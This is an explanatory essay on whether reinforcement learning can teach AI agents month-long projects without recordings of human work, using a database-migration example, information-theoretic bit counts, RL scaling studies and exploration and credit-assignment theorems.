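# Whether reinforcement learning makes recordings of long human projects unnecessary

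## The question and the two opposing arguments

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes whatever led to good scores more likely. The main alternative is imitation, in which the system learns to reproduce examples of the task done well. Developers of large language models use both methods, and in recent years have applied them to agents, which are language models that work through a task over many steps by running commands, editing files and reading the results. Agents now finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and some people expect them to run projects lasting weeks or months. Few detailed recordings exist of people doing projects of that length from start to finish. The question is whether agents need such recordings to learn to run long projects, or can learn from their own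 attempts.

### A four-week project and its record

Suppose a company keeps its customers' orders in an old database and wants to move them to a new one while still taking orders. Three engineers take four weeks. In the first week they list every program that reads or writes orders, but they miss a billing report that the finance department runs at the end of the month. In the second week they plan to copy everything over a weekend, but they test a sample and find that the full copy would take five days. Instead they write each new order to both databases and copy the old orders in the background. In the third week they compare the two copies and find thousands of orders dated one day off, because the databases treat time zones differently. In the fourth week they move a few customers to the new database, but a page becomes very slow, so they move the customers back, add an index and try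 again. Then the finance department calls about the billing report the engineers missed in the first week.

The finished code contains the index and the time-zone conversion. It has no trace of the weekend plan, of the estimate that ruled it out, or of the reason for moving a few customers first. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, list the same kinds of loss for software changes in general: discarded alternatives, revised assumptions, and the failures that led developers to add a test. They also measured whether the missing part is of any use. An automated reviewer that had only an AI agent's final code and the surrounding files found 23.0% of the problems on a reference list. With the full record of the agent's work it found 25.9%, and the record helped in only four of six set-ups. Four other ways of presenting and using the record raised the figure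 by four to seven points over the code alone. So the record does hold extra information, though much of it lies buried in command output and dead ends. (The experiment concerned reviewing, and agents' records. It did not train anything on them.)

A *trajectory* is the full sequence of what an agent or a person saw and did on a task. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes an agent's trajectory as a series of turns, each containing written reasoning, an action and an observation of what the action produced, with the final answer in the last turn. A *recorded human trajectory* is the full record of a person's work on a task, including the intermediate steps, mistakes and corrections. For the database project, it would include the commands, the error messages, the call from finance and, if someone had asked the engineers to think aloud, their reasons.

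Partial recordings of this kind exist. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collects 4,465 human trajectories from 134 competitions on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. The trajectories span about three weeks of work, and each is a series of saved code versions, 33 on average, with their scores. The strongest competitors returned to an approach they had set aside in 9% of the versions where a return was possible, and 78% of those returns ended with a better score than the version they had gone back to. Two AI agents on a subset of the same competitions almost never went back. This is the kind of habit one would hope to learn from a recording. But saved versions omit whatever people did off the site, and Kaggle competitors can consult a scoreboard, which the three engineers cannot.

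### How imitation and reinforcement learning would each proceed

Both methods usually start from a *base model*, a language model that developers have trained to predict text, most of it written by people, but have not yet trained by reinforcement learning. In the migration, the model serves as a *policy*, a rule (here a neural network) that gives the probability of each possible next action given everything that has happened so far. When the trial copy turns out to be slow, the policy might assign a probability of 60% to continuing with the weekend plan and 5% to writing to both databases.

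Imitation changes those numbers directly. Developers give the model a *demonstration*, which is any trajectory it is meant to imitate, whether a human or another model produced it. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they adjust the network so that each action in the demonstration becomes more probable at the point where it occurred. With the engineers' recording as the demonstration, the model learns from every step, including the one where the team gave up the weekend plan, but it gets no training on situations the team never met.

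Reinforcement learning needs no demonstration. On the migration it would go like this:

1. The model attempts the whole project in a test copy of the company's systems, say eight times. Each attempt is a *rollout* and yields a trajectory of its own.
2. A grader scores each rollout. An *outcome reward* comes only at the end and is often just 1 for success and 0 for failure. Here it might be 1 if every order and invoice matches after the switch.
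3. The training program subtracts the average score from each rollout's score. If one rollout of the eight succeeded, the average is 1/8, so the success gets +7/8 and each failure gets −1/8.
4. The program adjusts the network so that every action in the successful rollout becomes more probable and every action in the failed ones less probable, in proportion to those numbers. Then the model makes eight new attempts.

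Methods that work this way are called *policy gradient* methods, and the comparison within a group of attempts comes from GRPO, a common one for language models. In symbols, a rollout with reward R changes the network's parameters in the direction

(R − R̄) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where R̄ is the group's average reward, π is the policy, aₜ is the action at step t and sₜ is everything that came before it. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in parameters that raises the quantity after it fastest. (GRPO in its usual form also divides by the spread of the rewards.)

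Much of the dispute concerns two limits of this formula. If all eight rollouts fail, R − R̄ is zero for each of them and the model learns nothing. The model can therefore learn from a task only if its *pass rate*, the share of its rollouts on that task that succeed, is above zero. The formula also multiplies every step of a rollout by the same number, so it barely attempts *credit assignment*, which means working out which of many earlier actions caused the final result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, gives an example in which dozens of correct actions receive the same penalty as one wrong action at turn 3. In the migration, training on a rollout that failed because the agent overlooked the billing report in the first week also makes the agent's correct time-zone fix less likely. Such errors average out over enough rollouts, but how many are needed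 is a separate question.

Developers have several ways to make the problem easier. A *process reward* scores intermediate steps, such as a correct list of the programs that use the old database. A grader can also give partial credit at the end. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes office tasks with several conditions each, so an attempt that meets eight of ten can earn more than one that meets none. A *curriculum* orders the training tasks, usually from shorter or easier to longer or harder, so the agent might first move a single small table. A *warm start* is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations before reinforcement learning begins, which can raise the pass rate above zero. Recordings of people would most naturally be used for a warm start.

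### The case that recordings are unnecessary

The clearest statement of the optimistic view is an essay by two reinforcement learning researchers, David Silver, who led that field's work at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote its standard textbook. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that agents will come to learn mostly from their own interaction with the world, and over streams of activity that last months or years. They do not discuss recordings of long projects as such. Applied to them, the argument runs:

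1. Agents have surpassed the best humans at some tasks without any human examples. AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess by playing against itself, is the usual case.
2. Language models have learned long reasoning without human-written reasoning to imitate, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did in mathematics.
3. Long projects are similar to those tasks in the respects that mattered.

It would follow that agents can learn long projects from their own attempts.

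Silver and Sutton also argue that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong agent, and that an agent that only imitates takes over its teachers' errors. They suggest that a reasoner trained on the expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. This is a good reason to expect that an agent that only copies the three engineers will not do much better than they did, but it does not settle whether copying them is a bad way to begin. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that the essay itself uses as an example, started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton said there was nothing wrong with prior knowledge, but complained that researchers who are fond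 of human knowledge have tended to play down learning.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that projects like the migration are similar to Go. A Go program can play a game in moments, the rules settle who won, and a program that plays against itself wins about half its games however weak it is. None of this obviously holds for the migration. A rollout may take days, a flaw may surface only when finance closes its books, and the first thousand attempts may all fail. Silver and Sutton grant that earlier reinforcement learning never got from simulators with exact rewards to open-ended problems. They think the gap is closing, because agents can now operate computers as people do, and because many measurable consequences, such as costs, error rates and sales, can serve as rewards. An agent doing the migration could count failed orders, for example. They also accept that some experience can't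 be sped up, as with drug trials.

Another argument for the same conclusion doesn't involve training on whole projects. *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, a 2025 essay in the Interconnects newsletter, discusses Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports. According to the essay's reading of OpenAI's description, reinforcement learning made the model more reliable at the separate parts of this work, while its ability to work for a long time came from prompting and from letting it run longer. If month-long projects also consist of day-long pieces plus some bookkeeping, agents may need neither recordings of whole projects nor rewards at the end of them.

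### The case that recordings are essential

The opposing argument starts from the length of the work:

1. A month of work yields one late result.
2. An agent without examples succeeds by chance too rarely to learn from its successes.
3. Training cannot spread the credit for one result correctly over so many steps.
4. Only recordings of people can supply what is missing.

The conclusion depends on the last premise, which advocates seldom state. Without it, the first three premises show only that reinforcement learning needs some kind of help, which might be a curriculum, process rewards or another model's demonstrations.

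*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, focuses on how late the result arrives. It quotes the writer Steve Newman on work that lasts a month: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress." The agent would observe a great deal during that month. *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of long tasks from the Chinese company ByteDance, distinguishes a fast local loop, in which an agent runs tests and reads errors, from a slower external one, in which a judge scores what it submits. An agent can correct its work in response to either. But with a pure outcome reward, the training program turns none of those observations into a score, and the network changes only once the project is over. Some of the disagreement is over what "reinforcement learning" means. Silver and Sutton include adaptation within a single run, whereas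 below the term means training that changes the network.

To see how rare success can be, suppose the migration requires 1,000 correct decisions and the starting policy gets each one right 99% of the time. It would then complete the project about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9%, it would succeed more than a third of the time. Real projects are more forgiving because people and agents notice and repair mistakes. Still, two informed people can disagree sharply about whether reinforcement learning would have any successes to learn from, because their estimates of the starting policy's accuracy differ slightly. The technical term for the probability that a starting policy gives to successful trajectories is *coverage*.

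The worry about assigning credit grows as tasks get longer. Zhang reports that agents' trajectories in current research run from ten to more than a hundred turns and routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. The successful attempts in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* took 30 to 40 turns. The migration takes three people 480 working hours, about eight times the average expert effort on an *EdgeBench* task. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) still describes converting a single final outcome into reliable credit for intermediate actions as a central challenge, especially for decisions far from the end, which would include missing the billing report.

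### What "unnecessary" can mean

People who argue about this often have different claims in mind. The weakest is that agents can learn the skill without recordings, given enough attempts and computing power. One clear success would establish it. A stronger claim is that they can do so at a price someone would pay. Recordings also cost money. A thousand projects like the migration would take 12,000 weeks of engineers' time, or roughly 240 working years, though a company that records work it needed anyway pays much less. The strongest claim is that recordings add nothing, so an agent that has both recordings and its own attempts ends up no better than one that has only its own attempts. Someone can consistently accept the weakest claim and reject the other two.

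The answer also depends on which human material is supposed to be unnecessary. Recordings of people working on long projects are one narrow kind. Human text in general is a broader kind, and a base model has already been trained on a great deal of it, including database manuals and engineers' accounts of migrations that went wrong. Some developers add *mid-training*, a late stage of text prediction on data that resembles the tasks to come, which makes text and demonstrations harder to distinguish. Other models can also write demonstrations. These contain no recordings of people, although the model that wrote them may have been trained on some.

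Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to use none of it. The company is worth $5 billion, as Kahn reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). Its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." This plan goes much further than the question here requires. If an agent started from a base model and learned the migration by trial, that would show that recordings of long projects are unnecessary, but it would not test Silver's larger claim.

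Different kinds of evidence bear on the different premises:

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Agents have surpassed humans without human examples | Game-playing agents trained with and without human games |
| Language models learned long reasoning without human-written reasoning | Reasoning models that skipped the warm start, and comparisons with models that had one |
| Long projects are similar in the relevant respects | Experiments with agents on multi-step tasks; the record of deployed systems; cases where nobody can rerun the project or judge it quickly |
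| A month of work yields one late result | Calculations of how much information a final score can carry |
| Success by chance is too rare | Theorems on exploration; pass rates of actual starting policies |
| Credit cannot be spread over so many steps | Theorems on long sequences; experiments that vary the reward or the length of the task |
| Only recordings of people can supply what is missing | Experiments that compare human demonstrations, model-written ones and none |

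The record of deployed systems includes their *time horizons*, a measure from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A long horizon shows that the model has a skill, but we also need to know what the developer trained it on to tell whether recordings of people contributed to that skill.

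## Calculations of how much a single final result can teach

If a month of work ends in a single verdict of success or failure, a model can learn at most one *bit* from that verdict. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, calculated this limit for language models in the 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay that quotes Steve Newman on month-long projects.

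### Three bits per token against one bit per attempt

Ord compares how much a model can learn from each token when it is trained to predict text and when it writes text during reinforcement learning.

1. A model's vocabulary holds 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, so picking out one of them takes about 16 bits. A model with no idea what came next could learn that much from seeing the next token.
2. Once the model knows how common each token is, about 11 bits are left to learn. Later in training it can guess a good deal from the context, and the figure falls to about 3 bits.
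3. A success-or-failure reward gives at most 1 bit per rollout, however long the rollout is.
4. Reasoning models of early 2025 wrote more than 10,000 tokens per problem, which makes less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, Ord assumes a million tokens of output, or a millionth of a bit per token.
5. Three bits against a millionth of a bit is a ratio of three million, which Ord rounds to a gap "on the order of" a million.

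Some of these inputs are uncertain. METR allowed OpenAI's o3 model about 16 million tokens per task, including those it read, and the figure of one million output tokens is Ord's guess. He checks the 3 bits against the size of GPT-4, which he estimates had 10¹² parameters of about 30 bits each and was trained on 10¹³ tokens. That gives 3 bits of storage per token, but it shows only that the network could store that much.

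Newman's "one bit of learning per month" is the same sum for a longer task, and it holds for a single attempt. A developer who runs a thousand attempts side by side can get up to a thousand bits in the month, at a thousand times the computing cost. (Having to wait a month for any of them is a separate difficulty.)

### How the pass rate changes the figure

A verdict carries a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. A model that nearly always fails learns little from failing again. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, then showing it that answer teaches it up to

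−log₂(p) bits,

whereas telling it whether its own attempt succeeded teaches it, on average, at most

H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

As p falls, the first quantity grows and the second shrinks towards zero. An untrained model choosing at random among 100,000 tokens gets 16.6 bits of information from seeing the right token, and about 0.0002 bits from guessing and being told whether it was right.

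A verdict can't teach more than an answer, even though the second formula gives the larger number above a pass rate of 50%. The first formula covers only the case where this particular answer is right, while the second is an average. If a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, seeing the right answer provides 1.49 bits on average, while guessing according to those probabilities and hearing whether the guess was right provides 0.91 bits.

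If one attempt at the database migration takes 10 million tokens, a recording of the same length, at 3 bits per token, contains 30 million bits.

| Pass rate | Most that one final result can teach | Tokens of work per bit | Bits in the recording for each bit from one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 10 million | 30 million |
| 1% | 0.081 bits | 124 million | 370 million |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 877 million | 2.6 billion |

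Models learn less in real training than the lower rows of the table indicate. At a pass rate of 0.1%, there is a 99.2% chance that a group of eight rollouts contains no success, in which case the model learns nothing from it. At a pass rate of 1%, the chance is 92%. Learning is also erratic, because the rare group with a success produces a sudden large update.

H(99%) equals H(1%), so a model practising a step that works 99% of the time also gets only 0.081 bits per attempt. This matters for long projects, where 99% reliability on each step may not be enough. However, a single step is short, so the developer can run many attempts.

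Thirty million bits is a generous estimate for the recording. Three engineers typing 40 words a minute nonstop for all 480 hours would write about 1.2 million words, so most of a 10-million-token recording would be program output and other things they read. If a developer trained the model only on what the engineers wrote, the figure would drop to 4 or 5 million bits. This correction hardly matters next to gaps of this size.

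### Bits received and skill gained

All of these figures are upper limits. Ord notes that a model may fail to absorb the information available, and that much of what it absorbs may be useless, like the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. The engineers' recording also contains plenty of useless detail, such as the order in which someone opened files and the phrasing of a message to finance. Only a tiny part of it concerns the decision to write new orders to both databases. The upper limit for the reward also depends on how finely the grader scores the result. A grader that reported what share of the orders matched, to the nearest tenth of a percent, could convey up to 10 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few.

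A successful case of reinforcement learning provides a check on the argument, because it shows that a bit of reward and a bit of recording can't be worth the same. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from an AI company, counts 5.3 million attempts in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question. The rewards can therefore have carried at most 5.3 million bits, less than a fifth of the nominal content of one recording of the migration. Yet DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason at length about mathematics, and nobody expects a single recording to teach a model anything comparable.

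The ceiling seems to be real. Thinking Machines trained models on mathematics problems using LoRA, a method that adjusts only a small add-on to the network. With as few as 3 million adjustable parameters, the result matched training the whole network of 8 billion. We would expect this if the rewards contained little information to store.

The most plausible explanation for why reinforcement learning improves models quickly from so few bits is that those bits concern the goal itself. Text prediction rewards a model for predicting every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether the task succeeds. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) make this argument about demonstrations in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. A demonstration doesn't show which of its features mattered, so a model that imitates it has to learn them all. Over many scored attempts, the features that affect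 success repeatedly occur with high rewards, and the effects of the others cancel out.

They tested the idea by limiting how much training could change. In a model with 7.6 billion parameters, they let training adjust only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while imitation with the same 13 numbers reached 83%. The training involved about 90,000 attempts, which gave at most 90,000 bits of reward, but the whole improvement fitted into the 208 bits. In a second experiment, on harder problems, adjusting 13 numbers raised the average score over six mathematics tests from 40.3 to 50.1, while training every parameter raised it to 55.2.

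A comparison of compute also suggests that bits are a poor measure of progress. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, also from 2025, considers a model that had imitated 400,000 worked solutions written by another model and scored 60% on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. It estimates that imitation alone would need about 2 million solutions to reach 70%. Reinforcement learning from a similar start had reached 68% with roughly the same compute. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, Ord's figures give imitation a 30,000-fold advantage in bits per token, yet it had almost no advantage in compute here. The estimate extrapolates a trend and relies heavily on assumptions about the compute imitation requires, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to be consistent with the view that bits measure progress.

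But a few well-aimed bits are enough only when the model needs a small change. Morris and colleagues suspect that their Qwen model already had the knowledge and mostly learned a style, such as writing longer answers. Llama models needed about ten times as many adjustable numbers to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen had been trained on similar problems earlier. By contrast, programs that learned Atari games from nothing had to learn everything from the score, including how to make sense of the screen, and needed vast amounts of play for games that a person picks up in minutes.

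This is why mid-training matters so much to the dispute. It supplies information in bulk, until some of the model's rollouts succeed and reinforcement learning has only a modest correction to make. A base model already encodes what an index is and that databases handle time zones differently. The two sides disagree about whether running a four-week migration is a modest correction to that knowledge, and counting bits cannot settle the question.

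*Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) shows what happens when the correction is too large for the training provided. Its 1,877 synthetic tasks ask a model to diagnose failures in GPUs and in the training of language models. Imitating 1,200 correct solutions brought the score on the hard tasks to 0.785, while fifteen steps of reinforcement learning from the base model moved it only from 0.311 to 0.314. Fifteen steps is very few, and the tasks are variations on only 30 kinds of failure, which suits imitation. Stronger evidence comes from a later result, in which 60 steps of reinforcement learning after the imitation added no detectable improvement on tasks of the same kind, probably because the model now made the same mistake in every attempt, which left the training program little to compare.

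Ord explains the success of reinforcement learning differently. He thinks the shortage of information limits how broadly a model learns, so it can become very good at the tasks it practises but gains little on others. DeepMind's Atari programs reached superhuman play, yet training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. If Ord is right, an agent could learn database migrations from its own attempts without getting better at moving an office. This is a hypothesis about transfer between tasks, and recordings of migrations might not help it move an office either.

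### What more computing power buys

A low yield per token would matter less if developers could make up for it by training on more tokens. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord estimated how much more training this would take, using charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning models. Letting o1 think for 100 times as long raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The chart for the next model, o3, is consistent with this estimate, as a 10,000-fold increase raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

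Ord estimates that a gain as large as the step from one early GPT model to the next would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. Two older estimates suggest that 100 times more pre-training is worth about 1,000 times more thinking, and he doubles the number of zeros to convert thinking into reinforcement learning, which turns 1,000 into 1,000,000. The early increases were cheap because reinforcement learning began as about 1% of the training bill, so a tenfold increase raised the total by only about 9%. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

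He thinks the poor returns fit his calculation about bits, but they fit it only loosely. If reinforcement learning were a million times less efficient throughout, a curve of performance against the logarithm of computing power would move sideways and keep its slope. A flatter slope means that each further unit of computing power yields less than the last. Longer attempts could cause this. If the length of a rollout grows in proportion to the number of rollouts so far, the total computing power needed grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the computing power produces only ten times as many results. Reasoning models write longer answers as training proceeds, so this may be part of the explanation. It would also be a reason for pessimism about training on ever longer projects.

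Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, raises several objections to Ord's analysis in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Ord estimated his slopes from a handful of points on charts from which OpenAI had removed most of the numbers. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of its costs, and better algorithms have probably made the curve steeper since. The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Earlier models could not do some tasks however long they reasoned, so longer reasoning cannot replace more training for those tasks. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that the gains come largely with longer outputs, which users have to pay for each time.

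Its evidence on algorithms comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training recipes, mostly on mathematics. They found that performance follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R is the pass rate on held-out problems after computing power C, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the computing power at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate climbs. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run correctly predicted the next 50,000.

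The ceiling differed between recipes. Doing one calculation in the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger starting model overtook the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning. Counting bits per attempt would have predicted none of this, since the reward stayed the same throughout. It does explain why runs ended higher when the program ignored questions on which all attempts got the same score, and when it stopped using questions that the model already answered correctly at least 90% of the time.

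Ord's factor of 10,000 therefore seems specific to particular recipes and models at a particular time. But Khatri and colleagues' results don't support the idea that computing power alone is enough, because each of their runs was heading for a ceiling below 1. They studied single answers that a program can check, and left agents that act over many turns to future work. Nobody has a curve of either kind for the migration.

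### Recordings and other dense data

The calculations support one part of the case for recordings. When the pass rate is close to zero, a model learns almost nothing from the final result, so it first has to get information some other way. Recordings of people are one possible source, among others.

A stronger model can supply more feedback than a single final result. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained makes an attempt, and a teacher model calculates the probability of each token in it. Training then makes the tokens to which the teacher gives a low probability less likely, so the amount of feedback grows with the length of the attempt. Thinking Machines trained a model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than ten steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and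 used 50 to 100 times less computing power.

In that experiment, finding the skill took far more resources than passing it on. A teacher for month-long projects would need to have the skill already. People do have it, and that is a better reason to record them than the number of bits in the recording. But this reason applies only to the first such agent, because once one model can run the migration, however it learned to, it can teach the next without any recording.

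Feedback on every token can be less informative than it looks, as was the case with recordings. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* reports that teachers' scores contain substantial noise, and attributes the improvement from distillation mainly to suppressing improbable tokens, which doesn't depend on the teacher's guidance. A recording also covers only situations the engineers met, and over a long project one departure from those situations leads to another. A teacher that grades the agent's own attempts avoids this problem.

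An agent's failures also provide dense data. The record of a failed database migration contains millions of tokens of query results and error messages. Without any human involvement, a developer could train the model to predict these tokens, as in pre-training. The model would learn more about how databases behave, but less about how to plan four weeks of work.

Shorter tasks may provide the most information per token. If moving a single table takes 100,000 tokens and the agent succeeds half the time, it gets up to one bit per 100,000 tokens, almost 9,000 times the rate for the whole migration at a pass rate of 0.1%. Even a warm start on recordings that lifted the pass rate for the whole migration from 0.1% to 50% would improve the rate only 88-fold. But practice on single tables would never teach the agent to ask the finance department, in the first week, which reports it runs at the end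 of the month, because overlooking the billing report has no consequence when the job is one table. The agent could learn to ask from a recording, from an engineer's written account of a migration that went wrong, or from enough full-length attempts of its own. These calculations are no reason to prefer the recording to the written account.

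## Theorems on exploration and credit over long sequences

The calculations about bits take the pass rate as given. How quickly that rate falls as a project gets longer depends on the difficulty of *exploration*, the search for any sequence of actions that succeeds. Credit assignment, working out which actions contributed to the result, is a separate difficulty, and either can occur without the other. Someone guessing a four-digit code may need many tries, but once a guess works, they know exactly what to repeat. A shop owner whose yearly profit depends a little on each of a thousand decisions learns something from the profit figure every year but can't tell which decisions helped.

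### Blind search and the length of a project

Suppose a project needs K correct decisions, and an agent gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others, and cannot repair a mistake. The agent completes the project with probability q^K. For K = 20, this is about one in a million if q = 0.5 and about 12% if q = 0.9.

Suppose a grader rewards each right decision, and the agent can restart from its last success after a wrong one. Each decision then takes 1/q tries on average, so the whole project takes an average of K/q tries. For K = 20 and q = 0.5, that is 40 tries. The number grows only in proportion to K.

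| Chance of getting each decision right | Blind attempts at the whole project, K = 20 | Blind attempts at the whole project, K = 100 | Single decisions tried with rewards and restarts, K = 20 | Single decisions tried with rewards and restarts, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.05 million | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 38,000 | 22 | 111 |
| 0.99 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 20 | 101 |

Restarts are of little use if the agent doesn't know which points are worth returning to. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) took those points from a human recording, without training the agent to imitate it. The agent starts just before the end of the demonstration, where a single right action earns the reward. Each time it succeeds often enough, the program moves the starting point back a little, until the agent plays from the beginning. On a test problem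 where any wrong step means starting over, this reduced the training time from exponential in the number of steps to quadratic. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps, the agent scored 74,500 points, compared with 71,500 in the demonstration.

The method needs a simulator that can restore any moment of the recording. A company can restore a test copy of its databases to their state in the second week of the migration, but it can't restore what the finance department knew and expected that week.

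The formula q^K is only a rough guide to real tasks. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) tested a small language model that solved 83% of single school-level word problems. When two problems were chained, so that the second used the answer to the first, the model got 35% of the chains right, compared with the 69% expected if errors were independent. With three problems it got 20%, compared with an expected 57%. The paper attributes the gap to skills that single problems don't exercise, such as keeping track of intermediate values. Success can also be higher than the formula predicts if the agent repairs its mistakes. If the agent in the example notices and fixes 80% of them, q rises from 0.9 to 0.98, and its chance of getting through 20 decisions rises from 12% to 67%.

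### Combination locks

A cleverer search can't always avoid the exponential cost. The standard counterexample is a *combination lock*, a problem in which one sequence of actions earns a reward and every other sequence earns nothing. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove that for any learning algorithm there is a problem with A possible actions at each of T steps on which the algorithm needs at least

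T × (⌈Aᵀ/2⌉ − 1)

actions to have an even chance of finding the best policy. There are Aᵀ sequences, and each failure rules out only one. Trying them in turn takes at most T × ⌈Aᵀ/2⌉ actions, so the bound is nearly exact. With two actions and 20 steps, both figures are about 10.5 million.

Most locks are easier than this because the agent can see something along the way. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes a lock in which each right action leads to a new place and each wrong one to a dead end. An agent that acts at random until it first sees a reward still needs exponential time. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a similar lock to prove this for a common method, which has no basis for preferring either action before the first reward. But an agent that tracks where it has been and seeks out unfamiliar places can use each new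 place as a sign of progress. Laidlaw and colleagues cite a bound for such a method equal to the number of places times A times T. For 20 steps, that is 22 × 2 × 20, or 880 actions.

This works only if the agent recognises a place when it sees it again. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constructs locks in which each underlying place can produce many different observations. For some of these locks, no learner is efficient, even one that can restart from a well-chosen spread of places. An agent working on the migration faces a similar problem because it will never see exactly the same logs and files twice.

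These lower bounds all concern the hardest problem of a given kind, and the migration is unlikely to be one, because many sequences of actions would complete it. Some of its steps also provide early feedback, as when the trial copy shows that the full copy would take five days. But the agent gets no feedback on the billing report until finance calls. A project can therefore be mostly easy to explore and still contain a few decisions where the agent can discover the right choice only by reaching the end.

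### Why credit gets noisier

Let gₜ be ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ), the term for step t in the policy gradient formula given earlier. Each gₜ averages to zero over the actions the policy might take, because making one action more probable makes the others less probable. The terms for different steps are therefore uncorrelated, so their variances add. If every term has the same variance, the sum over K steps has K times that variance. The formula then multiplies the whole sum by a single score.

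Suppose, for example, that the final score is the number of right decisions and each decision is right half the time. Getting the first decision right adds 1 to the score. In a typical rollout, luck in the other decisions moves the score by about 2.2 if the project has 20 decisions and by about 16 if it has 1,000. The developer therefore needs about 50 times as many rollouts to judge the first decision equally well in the longer project.

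An all-or-nothing score is much worse. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on a task of n subproblems, each of which the agent solves with probability p once it has solved the earlier ones. The paper measures the signal-to-noise ratio of the policy gradient. The number of rollouts needed to average out the noise grows as the inverse square of that ratio.

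- If the agent gets a reward only for solving everything, the ratio shrinks as p^(n/2), so the number of rollouts grows as 1/pⁿ. This is the exploration problem again.
- If the score at the end is the share of subproblems solved, the ratio shrinks as 1/√n and the number of rollouts grows in proportion to n.
- If each turn gets credit for its own progress, the ratio falls no faster than 1/log n. It can even rise with n when the subproblems are independent.

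So the number of attempts needed grows exponentially mainly because the score is all-or-nothing, and its lateness adds much less. An example from Laidlaw and colleagues supports this. In a problem that rewards every right action, withholding all the rewards until the end hardly changes their measure of its difficulty. The case for recordings assumes that a month of work yields one late result. If that result is the share of orders, invoices and reports that come out right, the theorems no longer imply an exponential number of attempts, although the result still takes a month to arrive.

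Fu and colleagues assume that an agent never loses progress it has made. The assumption holds for a mathematician who has proved a lemma, but not for an engineer who can delete the old database. Their method also needs a list of intermediate points, which they take from one reference solution per task. A recording of the engineers would supply such a list for the migration, but so would their project plan.

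More general theorems allow for any pattern of rewards. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns from final scores alone, with a number of attempts that grows as the cube of the number of steps. It requires that the situations the agent could get into are not too varied, and that the learner's models can represent both the true rewards and the true value of each action. Going from 20 steps to 1,000 multiplies the cubed term by 125,000, so the growth is not exponential but is still large. The paper also constructs problems with only two steps where learning from final scores takes exponentially more attempts than learning from step-by-step scores, because the relation between actions and reward is complicated. For learning from data already collected, *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that final scores are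 no harder to learn from than step-by-step scores, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps, if the data cover the relevant behaviour.

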